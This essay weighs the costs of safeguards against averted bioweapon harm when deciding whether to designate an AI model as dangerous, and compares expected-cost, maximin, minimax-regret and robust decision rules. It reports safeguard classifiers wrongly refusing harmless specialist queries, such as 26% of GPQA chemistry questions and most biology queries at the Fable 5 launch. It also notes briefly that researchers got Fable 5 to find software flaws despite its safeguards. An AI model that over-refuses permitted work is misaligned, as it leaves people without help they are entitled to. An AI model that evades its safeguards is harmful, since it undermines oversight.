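The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays a report on the company's internal documents, gives figures that can convert these percentages into dollars. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and a gross margin of 33%, which leaves costs of about $8.8 billion. If all of that went on running models, an overhead of 1% would cost about $88 million a year and one of 20% about $1.8 billion. The 2026 figures are probably higher, since OpenAI forecast revenue of $30 billion for the year. S includes only the extra expense of designation, so it excludes the cost of any screening a company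 would do anyway.

Wrongly refused requests are rare on average. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, and the second refused 0.05% over a month of traffic. (Anthropic calls these false positives, but they are a different thing from designating a harmless model, and they occur even when the model is dangerous.)

The average understates how often classifiers wrongly block specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that this version wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives refusal rates for Claude models asked to screen biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless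 sequences and 82.8% of the toxins, while Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and 76.4%. The difference on toxins could be due to chance. Refusing a sequence doesn't prove that the model recognised it, but the comparison suggests that a developer can sometimes cut S substantially without losing much of H.

Anthropic accepted a high rate of wrong refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology queries because the alternative, it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to delay the release by weeks or months. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Anthropic said that its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes correct refusals. In August, Anthropic cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still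 go to a weaker model, Opus 5, so professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development. They lose whatever Fable 5's answers would have added to Opus 5's, which might be little for most questions and a lot for a few.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate in dollars. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Most users waited 19 days, until 1 July, to regain access. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, the suspension added little safety, though Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of that.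 Its account doesn't put a dollar figure on the lost access. Anthropic also bore a staffing cost, doubling its safeguards staff in the month before the launch by moving people from other teams. OpenAI made a similar choice in August, when it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a survey by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, gives some idea of what users lose. They used online choice experiments to find out how much American adults would want for giving up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the average was $124.50 and the median $11.40. With 115 million users, the average implies a benefit of $172 billion a year. An update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*, finds that the value per user fell slightly between March and July.

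That is the value of having any chatbot at all, whereas delaying one model takes away only its improvement over the others. If a new model would have made chatbots 5% more valuable to all 115 million people, a month's delay would cost them about $700 million. The 5% is invented, and the survey leaves out businesses and everyone outside the United States. The developer's lost sales are separate, because a sale that moves to a rival is mostly not a loss to society.

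The biggest gap is in medicine, where nobody seems to have estimated how many people die because a delay or refusal makes a treatment arrive later, either for Fable 5 or for any other model. At $8.75 million per death, 114 such deaths would add about $1 billion to S.

### A base case and its alternatives

The base case here is illustrative. It uses Righetti's 12,000 extra expected deaths a year at $8.75 million each, safeguards that avert half of them, one year of exposure, and a safeguard cost of $1 billion. That S would pay for an overhead of about 11% on OpenAI's 2025 costs, or about six weeks of the delay above. The averted harm is

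H = 12,000 × $8.75 million × 0.5 = $52.5 billion,

so R is 51.5 and p* is 1.9%. Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the rest alone.

| Change from the base case | H | R | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $52.5 billion | 51.5 | 1.9% |
| VSL of $14.2 million | $85.2 billion | 84 | 1.2% |
| VSL of $3 million | $18 billion | 17 | 5.6% |
| VSL of $1.3 million | $7.8 billion | 6.8 | 13% |
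| Economic loss of $0.57 million added per death | $55.9 billion | 55 | 1.8% |
| 6,000 extra deaths (all reviewers) | $26.3 billion | 25 | 3.8% |
| 2,000 extra deaths (specialist reviewers only) | $8.8 billion | 7.8 | 11% |
| 50,000 extra deaths (AI also helps find new viruses) | $219 billion | 218 | 0.46% |
| 1,054 extra deaths (gap between 5th percentiles) | $4.6 billion | 3.6 | 22% |
| 270,000 extra deaths (gap between 95th percentiles) | $1,180 billion | 1,180 | 0.08% |
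| Safeguards avert 10% | $10.5 billion | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| Safeguards avert 90% | $94.5 billion | 93.5 | 1.1% |
| S of $100 million | $52.5 billion | 524 | 0.19% |
| S of $10 billion | $52.5 billion | 4.3 | 19% |

The choice among official US values of a statistical life barely changes the threshold. Righetti started from about $7 million in 2020 and adjusted for inflation, while the Department of Transportation used $11.6 million for that year and has since raised its figure to $14.2 million. Switching from Righetti's value to the Department's lowers the threshold by about 0.7 percentage points.

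Using a global value for each death instead of the US one makes more difference. An epidemic would kill people worldwide, and Righetti accepts that lower values are defensible in a global context. In an appendix, Righetti marks $3 million per death as the preferred estimate, but still uses the US figure. The $3 million comes from a source that values each year of life at $100,000 and assumes about 30 lost years per death. With that value, the threshold is nearly three times the base case.

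Adding lost output barely changes the result when the VSL is $8.75 million, because Righetti's estimate of $0.57 million per death is only 6.5% of that. With a VSL of $1.3 million, the same loss would add 44%, so an analyst who uses a low VSL has more reason to count it.

The range for deaths moves the threshold most, from 22% to 0.08%, but the calculation behind those two rows is rough. It subtracts the 5th percentile without AI (146 deaths) from the 5th percentile with AI (1,200) to get 1,054, and does the same with the 95th percentiles (35,000 and 305,000) to get 270,000. But the difference between two percentiles can differ from the same percentile of the increase in deaths. For example, if three simulations give 1, 2 and 3 deaths without AI and 10, 4 and 5 with it, the medians are 2 and 5, which differ by 3. The increases are 9, 2 and 2, so the median increase is 2. The figures of 1,054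 and 270,000 are therefore only a guide to how wide the range is.

The share of harm averted depends mostly on what other companies do. Forecasters expected industry-wide safeguards to avert 90%. If attackers could easily switch to a rival's model, one company acting alone might avert only 10%, and its threshold would be nearly nine times as high.

A longer exposure may not change the threshold. Four years of exposure would quadruple H, but also the computing overhead, which recurs every year. Only a one-off cost, such as a delayed launch, would stay the same. If the whole $1 billion were a one-off cost, four years of exposure would lower p* to 0.48%.

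### The median and the mean

The base case sets the threshold too high because it uses Righetti's headline figures, which are medians across simulations. A rule that minimises expected cost needs the mean. Suppose an analyst thinks the extra deaths are equally likely to be 1,000, 12,000 or 144,000 a year. The median is 12,000, but the mean, which is the number of deaths society should expect, is about 52,000.

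Righetti does not give the mean, but the published 90% intervals allow a rough estimate. If the simulations follow a lognormal distribution, then

σ = ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.29 and mean = median × e^(σ² / 2).

With AI, the interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. That gives σ = 1.68 and a mean 4.1 times the median, or about 58,000 deaths. Without AI, the mean is about 4 times the median, or 8,000. Means do subtract, unlike percentiles, so AI adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year and the threshold falls from 1.9% to about 0.46%. (By coincidence, this matches the row for AI that helps find new viruses. That row also uses a difference between medians, so it is probably too high as well.)

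The same correction lowers the reviewers' threshold from 3.8% to about 0.7%, because their intervals are even wider and the fitted means differ by about 31,000 deaths instead of 6,000. This fit is cruder, because each end of the reviewers' interval is a median of several people's answers.

How much to trust the factor of four depends on how plausible the worst simulations are. In the fitted curve with AI, just over half of the mean comes from the top 5% of cases. A fifth comes from the 0.6% of cases with more than 1 million expected deaths a year, which would require something like a 40% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. That is hard to believe for attackers working alone or in very small groups. Dropping the cases above 1 million lowers the mean with AI to about 47,000 deaths a year, still more than three times the median, and puts the threshold at about 0.6%.

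Righetti gave the reviewers a similar warning about tails. Righetti's example is an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths (Righetti's instructions give 1.4 million), and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of 10 million deaths. A lognormal curve from 100,000 to 10 million gives too high an average, 2.7 million, or 1.7 million if the curve is cut off at 10 million. So a lognormal fit can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of four for the median to be the right number to use.

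### What happens to the test cut-off

A developer usually sees a test score rather than a probability, so how far the cut-off score should move when R changes depends on how well the test separates dangerous models from safe ones.

Suppose that safe models' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, that dangerous models' scores follow one with a mean of d, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. A score of x then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by e^(dx − d² / 2). Designation is worthwhile once the odds after the test exceed 1 / R, so the best cut-off is

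d / 2 − [ln R + ln(odds before the test)] / d.

A tenfold rise in R adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to ln R. The cut-off therefore falls by 2.3 / d standard deviations, or 1.15 when d = 2, whatever the odds were before the test. The table shows the effect on both kinds of error when the probability before testing is 5%.

| Cost ratio (R) | Test cut-off | Safe models designated | Dangerous models missed |
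|---|---|---|---|
| 5.15 | 1.65 | 5% | 36% |
| 51.5 (base case) | 0.50 | 31% | 7% |
| 515 | −0.65 | 74% | 0.4% |

With R at 515, the developer designates three-quarters of safe models, including many that score below the average for safe models. This cost ratio is well inside the range in the sensitivity table, though the result may look absurd to the people running the test. Across that range, the cut-off moves by 2.9 standard deviations, more than the distance between the average safe model and the average dangerous one. Replacing the median with the fitted mean moves it by about 0.7 standard deviations.

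Disagreement about R matters less when the test is better. With d = 3, the developer would designate 12% of safe models at the base-case cut-off and miss about 3% of dangerous ones. If R rose tenfold, the developer would designate 34% of safe models, compared with 74% when d = 2. With d = 1, the developer would designate 69% of safe models in the base case and nearly all of them after the tenfold rise, so the test would hardly affect the decision.

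In practice, d is largely a guess, because measuring it would require scores from a good number of models known to have the capability, and there may be none. Dangerous models' scores may also vary more than safe models' scores, and the formula would then no longer hold exactly. But a worse test should still make the decision depend more on the costs and on what the developer believed before testing.

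### When the decision holds and when it flips

Designation is the cheaper choice in every row of the sensitivity table if a model has more than a 22% chance of having the capability, and in no row if the chance is below 0.08%. Between those figures, the cheaper choice depends on which row's inputs the analyst accepts.

At a probability of 10%, designation fails only with the $1.3 million VSL, the specialists' 2,000 deaths, the 5th-percentile gap or a safeguard cost of $10 billion. At 2%, it passes narrowly in the base case but fails with the reviewers' 6,000 deaths. At 1%, it fails in the base case but passes with the fitted mean.

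We can also ask how many extra expected deaths a year would justify a $1 billion safeguard, with the other inputs at their base-case values.

| Probability that the model has the capability | Extra expected deaths a year needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 460 |
| 10% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 230,000 |

Someone who thinks the capability would add at least a few thousand expected deaths a year should designate at 10%, without having to settle many other questions. To designate at 0.1%, they would need an estimate of added deaths near the very top of Righetti's range.

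The calculations above change one input at a time, which makes the decision look more stable than it is. Changing several inputs together can make the threshold very high or very low, even if no single input is extreme. Combining the specialists' 2,000 extra deaths with the $1.3 million VSL gives an H of $1.3 billion and a threshold of 77%, so even a model that probably has the capability might not be worth designating. Combining 50,000 extra deaths, a $14.2 million VSL, safeguards that avert 90% of the harm and a cost of $100 million gives a threshold of about 1 in 6,000.

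Designation need not trigger every safeguard at once, which removes some of the difficulty. Suppose a classifier with a 1% overhead costs $88 million and averts half the harm. Its threshold is 0.17%. Now suppose a long delay would cost another $10 billion and raise the share averted from 50% to 80%. The extra 30 percentage points are worth $31.5 billion in the base case, so the delay's threshold is 32%, or about 8% using the fitted mean. A developer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous should add the classifier and skip the delay in both cases. At 10%, the classifier is still clearly worthwhile, but the delay is worthwhile only using the fitted mean.

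## Decision rules for when the probabilities are not known

The thresholds so far depend on the probability that the model has the dangerous capability and the probability that someone uses it in an attack. Tests and forecasts may be too weak to supply either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. This is deep uncertainty, in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on how to model them.

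In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) distinguishes pure from bounded uncertainty. Under pure uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no idea how likely each one is. Under bounded uncertainty, they know only that a probability lies within a range, say between 10% and 20%. The AI forecasts look more like bounded uncertainty with very wide bounds.

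### Four rules on one table

Suppose designation costs $1 billion and would avert a harm of either $0.5 billion or $52.5 billion, the base-case figure.

| | Cost if harm is low | Cost if harm is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Do not designate | $0.5 billion | $52.5 billion | $51.5 billion |

Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, given how things turned out. If the harm turns out to be low, designating costs $1 billion and inaction would have cost $0.5 billion, so the regret from designating is $0.5 billion.

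Minimising expected cost requires a probability of high harm, q. The expected cost of inaction is $0.5 billion + q × $52 billion, so designation is cheaper once q passes about 1%. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. That option is designation, even if q is one in a trillion, because its worst case costs $1 billion and the worst case of inaction costs $52.5 billion. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is also designation.

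Maximin over a limited set of probabilities suits cases where the analyst can give a range for q but not a single value. The analyst finds each option's highest expected cost within that range and chooses the option for which it is lowest. If q lies between 0.2% and 5%, the highest expected cost of inaction is $3.1 billion, so the analyst again designates. In this table, the rule is equivalent to setting q to the top of the range.

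All four rules agree when safeguards cost $1 billion. They come apart as the cost rises.

| Rule | What it needs | Designate if safeguards cost less than |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | One probability, here 2% | $1.54 billion |
| Maximin over a limited set | A range, here 0.2% to 5% | $3.1 billion |
| Minimax regret | Both harms | $26.5 billion |
| Maximin | The high harm | $52.5 billion |

If the delay costs less than $0.5 billion, designation is cheaper whichever harm figure turns out to be right, so no probability is needed. If it costs more than $52.5 billion, no rule supports designation. Between those figures, the choice of rule can matter more than any evidence about the model. For a $10 billion delay, maximin and minimax regret support designation, and the other two rules do not.

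The minimax regret cut-off of $26.5 billion is halfway between the two harms. An analyst who knows nothing about the probabilities would get the same figure by applying the Principle of Insufficient Reason and giving each harm a 50% chance. Sunstein calls that principle essentially arbitrary, since ignorance is no reason to think that outcomes are equally likely. The same objection applies to minimax regret here, because a developer who thinks high harm is unlikely, but can't say how unlikely, has no reason to act as if it had a 50% chance.

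The choice under minimax regret can also depend on an option that the developer does not take. Suppose safeguards cost $25 billion. The largest regret is $24.5 billion with designation and $27.5 billion with an ordinary release, so the rule favours designation. Now add the option of publishing the model's weights, which brings a net gain of $5 billion if the harm is low and costs $60 billion if it is high. The largest regrets become $30 billion for designation, $27.5 billion for an ordinary release and $35 billion for publishing the weights. Under this rule the developer should now choose the ordinary release, although publishing the weights ranks last and the costs and harms of the other two options have not changed.

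*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives the general pattern. If a policy helps under every distribution considered, or harms under every one, the choice is clear. Otherwise, choosing at random can reduce the worst-case regret. In the first table, the developer would designate with a probability of 99%. This would lower the worst-case regret from $0.5 billion to $0.495 billion, and few regulators would accept a random decision for so small a gain.

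*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) suggests interpreting worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for choosing wrongly. That works for customers who waited for a harmless model, but nobody can compensate people who died in an attack. The standard theory also assumes that the data come from the population to which the policy will apply, and the laboratory trial of novices does not meet that condition for newer models. Even with suitable data, exact solutions are known in very few cases, according to *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025).

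### How likely an attack must be for safeguards to pay

In a break-even analysis, analysts calculate how likely a harm would have to be for a precaution's expected benefit to equal its cost. People then judge whether the true probability is above or below that figure, so nobody has to choose a probability at the start.

An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, at $8.75 million each, costs about $22 trillion. Safeguards that cost $1 billion a year therefore pay for themselves if they cut the yearly probability of such an epidemic by

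$1 billion / $21.9 trillion = 0.0046 percentage points,

or about 1 in 22,000. The figure changes with the size of the epidemic and the VSL.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Cut needed at $1.3 million per death | Cut needed at $8.75 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.77 points | 0.11 points |
| 2.5 million | 0.031 points | 0.0046 points |
| 10 million | 0.0077 points | 0.0011 points |

Someone who opposes the safeguards because an attack is "very unlikely" must either believe that the safeguards would reduce the annual probability of an attack by less than 1 in 22,000 or dispute the estimated loss. Most people who say "very unlikely" have probably not considered numbers that small.

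It does not show that a particular model reaches the break-even point. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability and safeguards avert half the harm, the model would have to raise the yearly probability of attack by 0.09 percentage points to break even, a tenth of Righetti's estimate. If the chance is only 1%, the model would have to raise it by 0.9 points, almost exactly Righetti's estimate. (The base case gave 1.9% because it used median deaths.) Break-even analysis only requires judging whether an unknown probability exceeds a known number, but that is still hard for a model with a 1% chance of having the capability.

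Sunstein gives a much easier example, in which a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. He thinks the method fails when the range runs from zero to an enormous loss and nobody can say anything about the probabilities within it. Designation falls between these cases. If a model certainly had the capability, the averted harm would exceed the safeguard cost in every row of the earlier sensitivity table. The low end of the range is zero only because the model may lack the capability.

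Regulators have sometimes left out risks they could not quantify. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements, saying it could not quantify the risk. A break-even probability would at least have shown readers how unlikely an attack had to be for ignoring it to be reasonable.

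### Options that hold up across many futures

Robust decision making varies all the uncertain inputs together. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with analysis based on one best-estimate future. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes using computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures, then looking for the futures that matter most to the choice. The goal is a strategy that performs acceptably in most of the plausible futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

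The figures already used are enough for a small version. The options are no safeguards, an $88 million classifier that averts half the harm, and the same classifier plus a $10 billion delay, which together avert 80%. If the model has the capability, it adds 2,000, 12,000 or 50,000 expected deaths a year. Each death costs $1.3 million, $8.75 million or $14.2 million, and the probability that the model has the capability is 1%, 5% or 10%. Combining these values gives 27 futures. An option is acceptable in a given future if its expected cost is within $1 billion of the lowest.

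| Option | Futures where it is acceptable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 14 of 27 | $46.7 billion |
| Classifier | 25 of 27 | $11.3 billion |
| Classifier and delay | 3 of 27 | $10.1 billion |

The classifier does badly only when the model adds 50,000 deaths, the probability is 10% and each death costs at least $8.75 million. A developer could therefore install the classifier now and prepare to add the delay if new evidence raises the estimates of both deaths and probability to those levels. Under minimax regret, the developer would delay immediately because of the one scenario where every input is at its maximum.

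Counting 25 of 27 futures does not give a probability of 93%, because the futures are not equally likely. Adding more pessimistic futures would also make the delay look better, so the method still depends on judgement about which futures to include. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) wants experts, decision-makers and the public to work through such analyses together, which would at least expose that judgement to people who disagree with it.

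Climate researchers have used a decision rule based on regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best policy for each of several versions of a climate-economy model, then runs each policy in the other versions and measures how far it falls short of the best policy there. The preferred policy is the one whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. As the title indicates, this leads to faster cuts in emissions.

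Applications to AI are at an earlier stage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those that have received little preparation so far. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, uses four futures between radical abundance and catastrophe to argue that resilience to AI accidents is a good hedge for countries and companies. An undated forum post, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, proposes software that would generate thousands of scenarios for AI policy. These are arguments and proposals about strategy, not tests of whether to designate a particular model.

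*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, tries to produce the missing probabilities rather than decide without them. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have not happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. The US Treasury already does part of this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

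The paper also gives a formula for what an analyst misses by not doing this. If an imagined kind of catastrophe would happen λ times a year and cost ξ on average, an analyst who notices such risks only a fraction π of the time underestimates the yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

With a rate of 1% a year, a loss of $5 trillion and π = 0.2, the error is $40 billion a year. But the formula measures error against the underwriters' estimates, and there is no actual event to check those against. Separating the storytellers from the underwriters is a sensible way to keep vivid stories from driving up the probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI-assisted nerve-agent attack as an example but give no probability or loss for it, and they leave the benefits of AI out of the model. For now, the method is a way to get better inputs for H, but nobody has shown how good those inputs would be.

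### The case against precaution at any price

The precautionary principle is the best-known policy for acting without firm probabilities, but its versions differ greatly. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, does not mention cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. OpenAI's practice of designating a model when the company "cannot rule out" a capability is closer to Wingspread.

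Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both acting and not acting. He thinks the principle only seems to give guidance because people look at some of the risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more than forgone gains, so they pay more attention to a new danger than to a cure that is never developed.

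Suppose that releasing a model could at worst lead to an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, and that delaying it could at worst hold up a vaccine, so that 3 million people die in a natural pandemic. The strong precautionary principle rules out both choices. Maximin favours release, because the worst case of release kills fewer people, but it would favour delay if the estimate of deaths from delay were 2 million. In both cases, the result does not depend on which disaster is more likely. If the worst imaginable result of either choice is that everyone dies, maximin does not favour either.

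*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. This objection is strong when the rule is used to justify a long delay to a model that might speed up medical research. It is much weaker when the rule is used to justify a classifier with a 1% computing overhead, because it is hard to describe a credible way for that overhead to cause millions of deaths.

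Carpenter and colleagues argue that the ability to describe the end of the world in a war game is not a reason to adopt the most restrictive rule available, and that any such exercise should also consider how people would respond.

### When precaution makes sense

Sunstein supports precaution in some cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues for guarding against worst cases partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and partly because politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Someone who minimises expected cost can accept both arguments, since they correct for known mistakes in how people weigh disasters.

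The philosopher John Rawls argued that maximin is reasonable when three conditions hold together: people cannot assign reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the risk includes outcomes they could hardly accept. Sunstein explains how Stephen Gardiner adapted this argument to regulation, adding that the threat must be realistic. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Hardly anyone who had no idea of the odds would risk being shot for an extra $50.

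An epidemic that kills millions plainly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. The condition about probabilities is only partly met, because forecasters do give ranges, though wide ones. Whether the condition about gains is met depends on the safeguard. Most users would lose very little if a classifier slightly raised computing costs, but patients waiting for a treatment could lose a great deal from a long delay. Gardiner's argument therefore supports safeguards that impose small losses, and these usually pass an expected-cost test as well. It gives little support to safeguards that impose large losses.

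Sunstein proposes his Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks that cannot be assigned probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to the possibility that AI causes human extinction, and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence. That conclusion is reasonable, since no rule discussed here requires conclusive evidence, but it leaves open how much regulation the principle would justify.

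Irreversible harm gives a separate reason for caution, because waiting can bring information that would be useless once the harm is done. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having the capability. In the base case, releasing it without safeguards has an expected loss of $525 million over a year, which is less than the $1 billion cost of designation. If another test would show whether the model has the capability, and waiting for it would cost $100 million, the developer's expected cost would be $110 million, made up of the $100 million for waiting and a 1% chance of the $1 billion designation cost.

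The case for testing before release is much stronger when the release can't be undone. A developer can't recall a model's weights once they are published, and in that case waiting for the test saves $415 million. If the model will stay on the developer's own servers, the developer can release it, run the test during the first month and add safeguards if the result is positive. The expected cost is then 1% of a month's harm plus 1% of $1 billion, or about $54 million, which is half the cost of waiting.

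This argument for waiting still uses probabilities. Sunstein notes that without them, the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also makes its value hard to calculate. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as an attack can, because patients may die before a treatment arrives.

### Leaving deaths and dollars separate

Some people object to putting harms in money at all. They may think that deaths and dollars can't be measured on the same scale, that a single total hides who bears the loss, or that people have a right not to be endangered for someone else's profit. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice of a criterion for acceptable risk often reflects an unstated ethical view, and that some criteria rest on fairness, human rights or the consent of the people affected. European policy gives this position some official support. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes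 a European Commission communication from 2000 stating that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis".

AI laws set separate thresholds for casualties and monetary damage. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, but later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

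Dividing the damage limit by the casualty limit gives $20 million per person in California and $10 million in the original New York bill. The US health department's figure of $14.1 million per death falls between them. These ratios are not prices, because either limit is enough by itself and the laws do not require anyone to trade one against the other. Separate limits also produce odd results. An incident with 49 deaths and $900 million of property damage meets neither of California's limits, although it costs about $1.6 billion at $14.1 million per death. An incident with 51 deaths and no other damage meets the casualty limit at a cost of about $720 million.

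The definitions avoid putting a price on life because they cover only which risks count as catastrophic, not how much a developer should spend to reduce them. Deciding how much to spend implies a price. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would prevent 600 expected deaths, as in the base case with a 10% probability of capability. A developer that declines it because of its cost is implicitly valuing each prevented death at less than $1.7 million.

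British safety regulators face the spending question directly. A company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English courts have used that test since Edwards v National Coal Board in 1949, a case about a miner's death. If costs become grossly disproportionate at k times the benefit, the designation threshold is

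p* = S / (k × H).

With k = 3, the base-case threshold falls from 1.9% to 0.6%, and with k = 10 it falls to 0.2%. The preference for safety is explicit in this rule, which is an advantage over hiding a margin in the estimates. But H still includes a value for each death, and if deaths are the whole loss, setting k = 10 has the same effect as raising the VSL from $8.75 million to $87.5 million.

Fixed limits on individual risk avoid putting a price on deaths, but limits meant for the people around a single plant are too lax for a risk that reaches everyone. Koessler and colleagues give the limits for British nuclear plants, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths a year, spread over 8 billion people, are a risk of 1.5 in a million each, barely above the broadly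 acceptable level.

Analysts can often keep lives and money separate for longer than they do. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes robust decision making as an analysis with several objectives as well as several scenarios, so it can measure lives and money separately. At a 10% probability that the model has the dangerous capability, the $88 million classifier costs about $150,000 per expected death prevented, and the $10 billion delay costs about $28 million. Anyone who values preventing a death at between those two amounts would choose the classifier and reject the delay. Every official US value falls in that range, so people who disagree about the value can still agree on the decision. With the fitted mean of 50,000 deaths, however, the delay costs $6.7 million per expected death prevented, which is between the US health department's low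 and central values. The developer then has to choose a value, and the people at risk should be able to see it.
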